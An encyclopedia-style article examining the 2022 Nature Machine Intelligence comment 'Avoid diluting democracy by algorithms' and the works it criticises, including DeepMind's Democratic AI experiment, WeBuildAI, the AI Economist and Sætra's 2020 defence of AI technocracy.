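# "Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms": Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh on "democratic" AI

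## What the comment argues

*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* is a three-page article in which Henrik Skaug Sætra, Harald Borgebund and Mark Coeckelbergh criticise how artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the words "democratic" and "democratisation". *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it on 29 September 2022 as a Comment, a format for short arguments. It was peer-reviewed, but its evidence is a handful of papers that the three chose as examples, rather than an experiment or a systematic survey.

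Sætra worked at the time in the computer science, engineering and economics faculty of Østfold University College in Norway. The host of the Pondering AI podcast episode *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra* has since introduced him as an associate professor at the University of Oslo and the author of *How to Save Democracy from AI*. Borgebund worked at the same college, in the department of computer science and communication. Coeckelbergh is a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, and his book *The Political Philosophy of AI* came out in the same year as the comment.

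Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh mainly object to how researchers use the word "democratic". They argue that researchers call a system democratic because it has one feature of democracy, such as a majority vote, or because it is easy to access, and that the word loses meaning each time. They call this dilution. They also warn that citizens may end up with a smaller part in politics while experts, machines and a few corporations decide more. This warning takes up only a few sentences near the beginning and the end.

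### Three uses of "democratic"

One target is Democratic AI, DeepMind's 2022 method for training an AI to design rules that most players of an economic game vote for. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Sætra and colleagues regard the work as experimental economics (testing theories of how people decide by having them play games) with machine learning added. They grant that such research may be important and of high quality, but they object to the name because finding the most popular policy is only one part of what democracies do.

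They make a similar objection to WeBuildAI, a 2019 project in which Lee and colleagues had people specify what an algorithm should aim for. Such systems rely on preference aggregation, in which a fixed rule turns many people's stated preferences into one collective choice. If three of five people prefer plan A to plan B, for example, majority rule selects A. The rule doesn't account for anyone's reasons, or for whether an hour's discussion would have persuaded one of the three to choose B.

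Some researchers also use "democratise" to mean making AI more widely available, and others use it to mean publishing source code. The comment's example of the second use is a 2022 paper by Zheng and colleagues on the AI Economist, a system for designing tax policy. Access to the code behind a tax proposal doesn't give someone a say in whether the government adopts it. Sætra and colleagues call democratisation of this sort hollow unless it connects with something like public deliberation.

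### Four accounts of democracy

Sætra and colleagues accept that people can democratically govern a company, a school, a family or even an algorithm, as well as a state. But they want anyone who calls something democratic, at any level, to connect the term to modern democratic theory, and they offer three models and one critic as starting points.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter understood democracy as competition for office, in which citizens elect leaders and then let them govern. Leaders who face a competitive election have a reason to govern well. An algorithm that looks for majority support leaves out leadership. It may find a popular tax rule, but nobody has stood for office on it, weighed it against other strategic aims or risked losing an election over it.

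Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, built on Schumpeter and gave organised groups a central place. Unions, business associations and campaigns bring the views of different parts of the electorate into policy. A procedure that collects one preference from each individual leaves these groups out. Sætra and colleagues concede that rich groups can become too dominant, but they think organisations still help give voters a voice.

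Deliberative democracy, which draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is more demanding. In this theory, collective decisions get their legitimacy from citizens exchanging reasons, and the better argument should prevail, regardless of the money or persuasive skill behind it. The exchange may change what people want. In the encyclopedia entry *Democracy*, Harrison (1998) makes the same contrast between mutual discussion and "feeding opinions into a voting mechanism", but adds that discussion seems to work properly only among people who already have equal power and liberty.

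Sætra and colleagues suggest that algorithms which quantify and aggregate opinions can "arguably" not allow for people changing their minds through deliberation. That seems too strong. An aggregation rule turns a list of preferences into a choice, and people can deliberate and revise their preferences before the rule is applied. A group can talk for a week and then vote, as parliaments do. The objection does work against a system that only aggregates preferences.

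The political theorist Chantal Mouffe supplies the criticism of Habermas. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she agrees with the deliberative democrats that democracy needs more than aggregation, but thinks they misunderstand its main task. Her alternative is agonism, the view that conflict, power and identity belong to democratic politics and that citizens cannot reconcile all of their differences. On this view, emotion and rhetoric are legitimate too. A vote-maximising algorithm can record that a minority lost, but not that its members lost as farmers, say, or as speakers of a regional language, and intend to fight the matter again.

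### Harms, remedies and a larger fear

Sætra and colleagues expect dilution to do harm in two ways. First, it may weaken the idea of democracy itself. Professionals may come to confuse the historical concept with a loose analogy, and members of the public who see the label "Democratic AI" may not realise that it refers to only a fragment of democracy. They think this could happen even when researchers mean the word as a metaphor, and that it could eventually erode the belief that democracy is worth defending. Second, they expect dilution to harm research. A computer scientist who thinks a vote count has dealt with the democratic side of a project has little reason to seek out a political philosopher, so the two never work out together what AI could do for democracy.

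The remedies are fairly general. Developers who want to strengthen democratic institutions should allow for leadership, pluralism and deliberation, and should explore how AI might help people understand and discuss issues. Those who want to govern AI democratically can also draw on democratic theory. Sætra and colleagues cite Buhmann and Fieseler, who proposed a deliberative model for governing AI. Anyone who talks of "democratising" something should base the claim on one of the models of democracy. AI researchers should do their "political philosophy homework" or recruit people who have done it.

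Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh deny that democratisation just means access. Yet they also propose that meaningful democratisation may require closer engagement with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and they quote the aim of "affordable and equitable access for all". This proposal fits poorly with the rest of their argument. Presumably they see access as a precondition for taking part. That is sensible, but it means that people who make AI tools cheap and open do contribute something to democracy.

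The larger fear is technocracy, government in which experts in science and technology, or machines in their place, decide policy. Sætra himself gave a conditional defence of an AI version in 2020. The handbook overview *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual worry that AI may shift decisions away from citizens and their representatives and make those decisions harder to understand and question. Sætra and colleagues add that the corporations with the data, computing power and expertise could gain so much power that "oligarchic" would describe the system better than "democratic". They think this is arguably well under way.

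Sætra and colleagues say little about how loose vocabulary would dilute democracy. One possible link, which they do not spell out, is that if officials and voters accept that a program which finds the majority's favourite policy is democracy, they have less reason to protest when it replaces a parliamentary debate. Sætra and colleagues attribute the danger chiefly to the use of AI in political settings without enough debate, and hope that better theory will make researchers notice the danger. In a later article, *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, Sætra mentions dilution as a further risk alongside technocratic tendencies and the shift of power to private companies.

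### Which democracy?

Schumpeter is an odd ally for this argument, since his model of democracy is minimal. The entry on democracy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a "highly formal" kind of democracy, in which citizens vote to select among competing elites. The model does support the narrow charge, because Schumpeter's voters choose leaders, and a vote on the rules of an economic game falls outside his definition. But it does not support the fear about citizen involvement, because Schumpeter wanted citizens to elect a government and then step back. Bauwens, in *Chantal Mouffe on Deliberative Democracy and Agonistic Pluralism*, reading notes on a 1999 article of hers, also connects the rise of the "aggregation of preferences" model with Schumpeter's book. If that is right, the approach that Sætra and colleagues attack comes from the first theorist they recommend.

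The models also conflict with one another. Dahl treats lobbying by well-organised groups as normal politics, while Habermas wants resources to have no influence. A platform that filtered out anger and appeals to identity would be closer to Habermas's ideal but further from Mouffe's. A developer who wants to follow the comment therefore needs to know how many of the models a "democratic" system must satisfy, and the text supports more than one answer. In one place it describes leadership, elections, organisations, deliberations and pluralism as all "crucial components" of democracy. In another it says that talk of democratising should rest on "one of the models". Requiring all of them would mean combining them in a way that the theorists themselves would not accept. If one is enough, a developer can choose Schumpeter's, ignore deliberation entirely and still call the system democratic.

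A defender of Democratic AI could go further and deny that the word "democracy" is misused at all. The Stanford entry defines it broadly enough to cover thin arrangements as well as richer ones that include equality in deliberation and coalition building, and treats which forms are desirable as a question for normative theory, not definition. On that definition, a majority vote among players is a thin kind of democracy, and the useful question is whether it is good enough for the purpose. Even then, the comment would be right to demand that researchers name the model of democracy they have in mind and admit what it leaves out.

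### How common is the habit, and does it change anyone's mind?

A few hand-picked papers cannot show a tendency in a whole field. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues provided much better evidence two years later in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024). They searched the main venues for machine learning and natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for words beginning with "democra". Filtering left 916 excerpts from 506 papers. In 213 of the papers the theme was democratisation, and the word mostly meant easier access or lower cost. Of these, 59 per cent did not state what was supposed to bring democratisation about, and 75 per cent did not state its goal. Across the wider set, 181 papers cited no work from outside computer science, mathematics and linguistics.

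The findings of Subramonian and colleagues strongly support the complaint about access and theory, but they qualify the complaint about majority voting. Papers that discussed democracy in other ways tended to associate it with deliberation, debate and diversity, which Sætra and colleagues want researchers to think about. Subramonian and colleagues also found authors calling majority voting, consensus and random selection democratic, although a single decision can hardly use all three. This suggests that researchers were confused about democracy more than they reduced it to one idea.

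There is only indirect evidence on whether the habit does harm. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) varied the term for the same system. Tech Monitor reported that respondents saw "artificial intelligence" as more complex and less controllable than a "computer program", and that the wording also affected ratings of fairness and trustworthiness. A "democratic" label might well make a product look better, but that wouldn't show that it changes what people think democracy is.

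The public's idea of democracy looks hard to change. Chu, Williamson and Yeung, in *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy*, showed 6,150 people in six countries pairs of imaginary countries and asked which was more democratic. Free and fair elections, compared with none, raised a country's chance of being chosen by about 17 percentage points, strong civil liberties by about 16, and a leader who frequently followed the majority's preferences by about 10. Ordinary people thus treat majority support as one part of democracy and not the largest, much as Sætra and colleagues do. Chu and colleagues also found little sign that authoritarian governments had redefined the word, even in Egypt and Thailand.

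Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, tested the label more directly. They gave 5,008 Americans and Poles news-style reports of a party seizing control over election results or the media. Some versions included a justification that appealed to democracy. In the United States, the justifications made little difference, and many readers could not recall them. In Poland, where the study was designed to make people pay attention, support rose slightly, but only among the party's own supporters.

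Other evidence, however, suggests that ideas about democracy can differ and can shift, at least through deliberate teaching. Welzel and Kirsch (2017) found that people in many countries hold "authoritarian notions of democracy", which let them support democracy in surveys while living contentedly without it. In an experiment across 33 countries described by Democracy Without Borders, a three-minute explanatory video raised both support for democracy and knowledge of it. None of these studies applied the word "democratic" to an AI system, and none tested AI researchers, who read such labels far more often than the public does. Present evidence seems to give little support to the fear of public confusion, while the fear about professionals remains untested.

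### Later work on "democratising AI"

The following year, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, did some of the sorting that the comment calls for. They separated four things that people mean by the phrase:

- *use*: more people can use AI tools;
- *development*: more people can help to design and build them;
- *profits*: the money that AI earns spreads more widely;
- *governance*: more of the people affected have influence over decisions about AI.

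Democratic governance and democratic development can conflict. If the public would rather restrict a dangerous model, democratic governance requires limits on access, which hinder democratic development. Seger and colleagues suggest that drug-discovery software might call for such limits, because it directly benefits a fairly small group of researchers and others could use it to design chemical weapons. Sætra and colleagues object that access without deliberation is hollow. Seger and colleagues' account supports a stronger objection to using "democratic" to mean access, which is that such access can go against what people would have decided democratically.

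Seger and colleagues cite the comment once, to support the remark that some forms of democratic governance suit a given context better than others. They propose a different remedy, however. Sætra and colleagues want researchers to keep the word and ground it in theory, whereas Seger and colleagues advise anyone who means "make available to everyone" to write "broad accessibility" instead. The latter advice is much easier to follow, and Subramonian and colleagues repeat it.

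Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, cite the comment among criticisms of a technology industry that confuses mass distribution with democratisation, although the comment's stated target is academic research. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) takes the argument about industry further, arguing that wide access to large models leaves control with their owners, who in effect lease them out.

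Usage remains mixed. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) still explains democratisation as accessibility, open participation and shared knowledge. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) require democratic governance and alignment, and propose a scale of levels so that an organisation can be more or less democratic. This avoids the all-or-nothing question that the comment leaves unanswered. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies the mathematics of voting to AI, states at the start that it means governance, and acknowledges that democratic control involves more than aggregating feedback.

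In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) place the comment, along with work by Seger and colleagues, among works that ask what democratised AI should look like but neglect why anyone should want it. One common answer is that participation produces better systems, but by that reasoning another form of governance would be preferable if it produced even better ones. Wielinga and Buijsman base their own answer on how people ought to treat each other. They argue that people whose lives an AI system shapes should have a voice in it and that decision-makers should take that voice seriously, because otherwise the developers dominate those people.

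In support, Wielinga and Buijsman describe another 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, on an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make people think it fairer. They did think it fairer when they could discuss and change the division, although 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as a sign that people value having a say apart from what they get out of it. They admit a simpler interpretation, that the groups tried the alternatives and saw that the algorithm's division was already the best available.

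## DeepMind's "Democratic AI" experiment

Democratic AI, the comment's first example, uses votes to settle how people should share wealth they have produced together. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a neural network to divide a common fund among the players of a game, then asked players whether they preferred its method to several others. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules for auctions, taxes or elections so that people pursuing their own interests still bring about the result the designer wants.

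### The investment game

Four people play online for real money. In each round every player receives some coins, called an endowment, privately decides how many to put into a common fund, and keeps the rest. The software multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a rule divides it among the four. One of them, the "head" player, receives 10 coins a round. The other three, the "tail" players, each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. The researchers assigned these roles at random and kept the endowments the same for all 34 rounds.

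The researchers compared the AI's rule with three standard ones. Strict egalitarian sharing divides the fund equally. Libertarian sharing gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in. Liberal egalitarian sharing divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that each player gave, so someone who gives both of their 2 coins gets twice as much as someone who gives 5 out of 10.

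Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2, the head player contributes 5, and each tail player contributes 2. The contributions total 11, and the fund grows to 17.6. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5. The head player therefore gets 0.5/3.5 of the fund, and each tail player gets 1/3.5.

| Rule | Head player's payout | Each tail player's payout | Head player's total, including the 5 coins kept |
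| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The tail players do best under the liberal egalitarian rule, but only while the head player keeps contributing. Under that rule, the head player ends the round with 7.5 coins after contributing 5, but with 10 after contributing nothing. If the head player contributes nothing, the fund shrinks to 9.6 coins and each tail player's payout drops from 5.0 to 3.2. Equal sharing also gives the head player a reason to withhold, since contributing nothing leaves them with 12.4 coins and contributing 5 leaves them with 9.4.

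Real players behaved much as one would expect from this arithmetic. Koster and colleagues found that contributions fell over ten rounds of equal sharing. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat. Libertarian sharing encouraged people to contribute, since they got back 1.6 coins for every coin they put in, but it left the tail players with far less than the head player. To be popular, a rule has to please the three poorer players without discouraging the richer one from contributing.

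### Training on votes

Each group first played ten rounds of equal sharing, then ten under "referee A" and ten under "referee B". Players then voted on which referee should run four final rounds. Koster and colleagues explain in DeepMind's announcement of the study that one referee used a fixed rule and the other used the AI's. Players knew the referees only as A and B, and had to work out from their own payouts how each one divided the fund.

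The AI's rule came out of a loop with four stages:

1. The researchers recorded people playing the game under many different rules and endowments.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate those people, by predicting how many coins a player would contribute next. They also gave each simulated player a way of voting.
3. A separate network, the mechanism designer, divided the fund in simulated games. Reinforcement learning adjusted it 10,000 times to raise the number of votes it could expect against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among rules that blend the three standard ones.
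4. The researchers froze the network, tested its rule on new people, and used the new data to improve the simulated players for another pass.

The simulated vote depends on a player's payout divided by their endowment, summed over the game. The probability of a vote for A rises along an S-shaped curve with the difference between the sum under A and the sum under B. In the worked round, a tail player's ratio is 2.5 under the liberal egalitarian rule and 1.6 under the libertarian one, so a simulated tail player would lean towards the liberal egalitarian rule. The head player's ratios are 0.25 and 0.8, so a simulated head player would lean towards the libertarian rule.

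These simulated voters have no opinions about fairness and consider only what they themselves received. This was a reasonable approximation of the human players. In the preprint's supplement, Koster and colleagues report the results of a questionnaire that players filled in after voting. By far the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they expected to be better for them individually.

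### The rule and the vote counts

The network learned a rule that resembles liberal egalitarian sharing because it rewards people for the fraction of their endowment they give. But it returns almost nothing to players who give less than about half. The head player in the worked round gave 5 of 10 coins, which is roughly at that threshold. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, which kept the rule simple enough to draw as a chart.

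The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against strict egalitarian sharing, 60.8 per cent against libertarian sharing and 54.5 per cent against liberal egalitarian sharing. Its lead over liberal egalitarian sharing depended on how unequal the group was. It took 64.5 per cent when everyone had 10 coins, but 47.4 per cent in the two most unequal conditions combined, where Koster and colleagues report no reliable difference between the two rules.

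A table in the preprint separates those two conditions. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the AI's rule got 51.8 per cent of the vote, but with 10, 2, 2 and 2 it got only 43.5 per cent, or 162 votes out of 372. Where inequality was greatest, most voters preferred the rule philosophers had already thought of. Some of that gap may be chance, because players in the same group tend to vote alike. The published significance tests can't show whether it is, because they test only whether the AI's rule was more popular, not whether it was less popular.

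The researchers also trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, new players preferred the AI to these referees by 62.4 per cent in the published version (63.3 per cent in the preprint). The referees responded less than the AI to what people contributed, and gave tail players too little credit for contributing generously from a small endowment. They had practised on only three games with simulated players, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat experienced policymakers, such as those in a finance ministry.

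### Economics, machine learning and democracy

The comment's description of the study as experimental economics with machine learning added seems right. The game is a variant of the public goods game, which economists have used for decades to study cooperation, and the main novelty is a program that searches for a rule that wins votes. This leaves open whether the experiment is democratic, because economists also run experiments in which the players govern themselves.

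Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026), in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, had groups of five play a similar game for 25 rounds. In every round the players voted on whether the fund should go to higher contributors, to lower contributors or to everyone equally. When voting was free, players contributed an average of 6.99 of their 10 units, compared with 3.88 in groups that had equal sharing and no vote. When each vote cost 3 units, players abstained 40 per cent of the time and contributions averaged 5.12.

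Some of the gain may come from rewarding contributors, regardless of who decides to reward them. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) isolated the effect of democratic choice and found that a policy increased cooperation more when the subjects had chosen it democratically than when the experimenters imposed it. Koster and colleagues' study could not detect such an effect because the researchers imposed both referees and left out of their analysis the four rounds that players spent under the referee selected by vote.

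Those players could do little besides contribute and vote. They could not talk to each other, propose a rule, choose which rules would compete, or form an alliance. They also did not shape the rule they were voting on, since it came from other people's games and the researchers had frozen it beforehand. On the podcast Pondering AI, Sætra described the system as one that analyses the people in a group and looks for solutions most of them would support, which overstates the influence the voters had.

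Each group's vote was settled by a weighted lottery, not by majority rule. If three players voted for A and one for B, the group had a 75 per cent chance of playing its last rounds under A and a 25 per cent chance of playing them under B. This gave nobody a reason to vote strategically, and it gave a lone head player some chance of winning the vote. The "majority" in the paper's results is the researchers' count across all the groups.

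Schumpeter's model fits the experiment better than Sætra and colleagues allow. Players thought they were choosing between referees, each of whom had governed them for ten rounds, and the human referees earned money for every vote, so the vote resembled a small competition for office. But there were no campaigns, no decisions larger than how to split one fund, and no second election in which players could remove a disappointing referee.

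Dahl's model would require organised groups. The three tail players had a common interest and three of the four votes, but they had no way to agree on a joint action, such as withholding their coins until the head player gave more. Deliberative democracy would require the players to exchange reasons before voting. A head player might then persuade a tail player that a harsh rule makes contributing pointless. In the actual game, tail players could learn this only by watching the fund shrink.

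Mouffe's agonism would require room for conflict over the terms of the game. Players saw each other as icons and could not dispute why one had 10 coins and the others 2. They voted on the fund but never on the endowments, which caused the inequality.

A chat window and repeated elections would be easy to add for human players, but they would make training the AI much harder, because the simulated players would have to imitate arguments and changes of mind as well as how many coins people contribute.

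### Koster and colleagues' defence

Koster and colleagues offer a good reason for using votes. AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative, so it is better for thousands of players to help set an AI system's aim than for a few engineers to pick it. Still, the researchers chose the game, the rival rules and the voters, whom they recruited through crowdsourcing sites in Britain and the United States.

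They also discuss the tyranny of the majority, in which a majority uses its votes to override a minority. They think it matters less in their game, where the minority is the richest player, but accept that the method could harm minorities elsewhere. One remedy they suggest is to build protections for minorities into the training objective, much as laws protect them from election outcomes.

In another experiment, they trained a second AI rule on simulated players who were perfectly rational and self-interested. With unequal endowments, this rule gave money mainly to the tail players and neglected the head player, who soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost. Of the people who tried both rules, 57.2 per cent preferred the one trained on human behaviour. The experiment shows that the head player, the minority in this case, was protected because the others needed that player's money, and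 a poor minority would not have this leverage.

The preprint and the published paper both state that the results do not support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention, and both cite Sætra's 2020 article there. The comment cites the same article when it warns of technocratic tendencies, but it mentions neither this disclaimer nor the discussion of majorities.

Koster and colleagues say that their method is for developing policy and that implementation should stay with elected representatives, but much of politics consists of deciding which policies to develop. In the preprint's supplement, they say that humans keep control partly by specifying which rules compete, and that human policymakers make the final judgement about a new rule. These humans are researchers and officials, while citizens vote on the options they are given. This arrangement offers much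 less protection against rule by experts than against rule by machines.

Koster and colleagues use "Democratic AI" for a research method, but nine days after their paper appeared, the University of Exeter's press release *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions* used the name for the AI system itself. It also reported that players liked the system better than "any human-designed system", which was not true of the most unequal groups. In the same press release, the economist Oliver Hauser, one of the paper's authors, more cautiously called the approach "only a prototype".

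### "Deep mechanism design"

Several of the same researchers returned to the experiment in *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It surveys the use of neural networks to design auctions, taxes and rules for sharing. The article describes the investment game at length, but the phrase "Democratic AI" appears only in its reference list, in the title of the 2022 paper.

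Tacchetti and colleagues submitted their review in November 2023, fourteen months after the comment came out. In it, they also accept the comment's main criticism. Citing the comment, they write that systems trained on votes or numerical rewards offer "only a limited version of democracy", which leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They hope language technology will help people reach agreement by deliberating as well as by voting, a direction DeepMind took with the Habermas Machine. They do not say whether "Democratic AI" was a bad name, or whether the comment is why they stopped using it.

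Tacchetti and colleagues don't maintain this concession throughout their review. In the opening paragraph, they describe democracy as something that "permits preference aggregation over the population", which is close to the view that Sætra and colleagues attack. They also write that the 2022 study combined votes by "a simple majority rule", although a lottery decided each group's last game. In a passage on adversarial attacks, they warn that participants who know that their behaviour will train a mechanism may try to sway the final policy, which is a reliability problem for an engineer but would be ordinary politics for Dahl.

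One later method they describe reduces the researchers' influence. It starts from random rules instead of rival rules devised by experts, collects votes, trains a new rule on simulated copies of the voters, and repeats. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule more popular than strong rules designed by people. Participants still could not propose anything themselves.

The newer label, "deep mechanism design", has caught on, and it suits work that doesn't claim to be democratic. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an AI planner hands out resources from a common pool, and players decide how much to give back. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) uses the label for its own work and trains its planner on simulated populations instead of data from human players.

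## Sætra's 2020 defence of AI technocracy, and two examples he later criticised

Two years before the comment warned of technocracy, Sætra (2020) argued in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* that a society could reasonably let AI make much of its policy, provided that people still set its goals. He treats the value of democracy as an open question. In his view, a writer who assumes from the start that democracy is good must treat any challenge to it as bad, and never considers the alternatives fairly. He thinks leaving the question open could also help democracy, because its supporters would have to show why it is good instead of merely saying that it is.

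In the technocracy Sætra has in mind, citizens or their politicians decide what a good society is, and machines choose and carry out the policies to achieve it. He deliberately picks an extreme case in which the AI issues binding rules instead of nudging people, works largely without human involvement, and reasons in ways people cannot follow.

### The magical decision box

Sætra asks whether a society should use a decision-making box of unknown origin that it has found. In this thought experiment, people give the box goals, constraints and information, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests have shown that these policies meet the goals much better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how the box reasons, even after the fact.

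The thought experiment lets him set aside technical problems such as biased training data and ask what would still be wrong with rule by machine. His argument for using the box, or an AI as good as the box, has three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should implement the policies that do best by that standard.
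3. In certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies.

He assumes the third premise without arguing for it. He did not believe that the AI of 2020 could run a technocracy, and says that readers can consider the paper "null and void" until some AI can. The premise also covers only "certain areas", but his preliminary conclusion is that AI should have the power to discover and enact "our policies" in general. A democrat would dispute the second premise, because it leaves no room for the idea that a policy can be right partly because the people chose it.

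### Five objections and Sætra's replies

The first objection, which Sætra traces to Aristotle, is that people need full political participation to be satisfied. He replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that citizens of large states already leave most policy to representatives and bureaucrats. If politics dealt only with basic values, more people might be able to follow it and join in. He concedes that this might still fall short of "full" participation.

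A related objection is that people will not consider a government legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that some philosophers, such as Thomas Hobbes, base legitimacy on the security a government provides, and that others value democracy only for its results. He also argues that citizens would be more equal under an AI technocracy, because they would all be free to debate values and all be excluded from making policy. This argument is weak, since an absolute monarch's subjects are equally excluded too. He seems to recognise that these replies are not enough, because he adds that an AI technocracy must include some form of participation.

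Others object that computers cannot be moral and so should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra points out that, taken literally, this would forbid self-driving cars and even brake assistance. He adds that a machine without morals also cannot be corrupted by power. The brake example shows that the objection is too broad, but it does not answer a narrower objection, that computers should not decide whose purposes come first. A government has to make that decision, whereas brake assistance serves a purpose the driver already has.

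On transparency, Sætra replies that people can judge an AI by its results, as politicians already do with economists whose reasoning they cannot follow. The legal philosopher John Danaher argues that having a problem today is no reason to accept a more serious form of it. Sætra responds that he claims only that an AI technocracy might be better than what we have, not that it would be ideal. But a politician who doubts one economist can ask another to check the work, which is not possible with an opaque AI. Results are also a poor guide if, for example, a tax reform takes ten years to show its effects and a recession begins in the third year.

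The last objection is that nobody would be accountable for the machine's decisions. Politicians answer for bureaucrats because they are supposed to control them, but they would not control the AI in the same way. Sætra suggests making the AI's producers legally responsible, or setting up a human council to direct and supervise it. The council would face the transparency problem again, because it would have to supervise decisions its members could not understand.

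### Why the defence is "shallow"

Sætra uses "shallow" in two senses. The three premises alone are shallow because they ignore the objections, and the finished defence is still shallow because it leaves out other important matters, including discrimination, personal freedom and whether messy political problems have optimal solutions.

He supports AI technocracy only if people keep control of society's values and goals through a democratic process, and can monitor the AI, correct it and take over if it fails. He mentions the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted many machine-learning models because their designers had trained them on normal behaviour. He would accept a magical decision box made by God, but real AI comes from companies that mostly want to make a profit, which makes close supervision more important.

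He offers two options for the democratic part. A country could keep its representative institutions but give them less to decide, or it could try new forms of participation. His example of the second is WeBuildAI.

### WeBuildAI

412 Food Rescue is a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and caterers. Its dispatchers matched each donation by hand with a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or shelter, and volunteers drove it there. A fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent building an algorithm to match the donations, with 23 participants drawn from the staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors.

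The method had four steps:

1. Participants answered 40 to 50 questions in which they chose between two possible recipients. The recipients differed in such things as distance from the donor, local poverty and the time since their last donation. From the answers, a program estimated how much each participant cared about each factor.
2. Fifteen participants went on to write their own scoring rules and compare them with what the program had learned. Ten preferred the learned model and five their own rule.
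3. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients. Software combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives points for position. With three recipients, for example, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place none.
4. A dispatcher saw the twelve recipients with the most points and made the final choice.

Votes were weighted by role. All but one of the participants wanted this, and on average they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Three staff members shared the 46 per cent, so each had about five times the influence of one of the eight recipient organisations.

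Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The dispatchers' choices scored 68 and the algorithm's 42. The algorithm would also have sent more food to poorer areas and cut the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Sætra writes that WeBuildAI increased the efficiency of the service, but 412 Food Rescue had not yet used the algorithm. The test could not establish whether the new recipients would have accepted the food, or whether volunteers would have made the trips.

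The participants trusted the algorithm and thought it fair, but nearly all of them were glad that a human dispatcher made the final decision. One staff member said that a computer would never know that a certain place loves peaches and makes peach pies. WeBuildAI therefore provides some evidence that people will accept advice from an algorithm they helped to design, but much weaker evidence that they would accept one that enacts policy by itself, as in Sætra's technocracy.

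### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, used reinforcement learning to design an income tax for a simulated economy. Four workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The least skilled earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker learns by trial and error to earn as much as possible with as little labour as possible, and each extra coin is worth less to it than the one before.

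Another program, the planner, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets in each of ten tax periods, and the workers share the revenue equally. The planner is trained to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all own the same, and productivity is the total number of coins. The workers and the planner learn at the same time, so the planner has to allow for workers who respond to a high tax by building less. This makes training unstable, because each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set from 10 to 100 per cent.

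The planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher than the next best system, a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. Sætra says the AI Economist can improve productivity and reduce inequality together, but this is true only in comparison with the other tax systems.

Some workers learned to game the tax by alternating between high and low incomes, but the planner still did well. Zheng and colleagues also tried one of the AI's tax schedules on people, who played a simpler version of the game, without trading, for money. The schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity, and better on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players.

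A later version by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), also called *The AI Economist*, is the preprint of the 2022 paper that the comment cites. In a simple economy where the workers and the planner each make only one decision, the planner set almost the same taxes as Saez's formula, which are optimal there in theory. In a more complex economy with four workers, it beat the formula by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity.

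Both papers warn against applying their results to real economies. So does a follow-up on Covid-19 policy, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which describes its work as a proof of concept. Sætra had suggested pandemic response as a possible use of AI. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that results from simulated economies are only as reliable as the model used.

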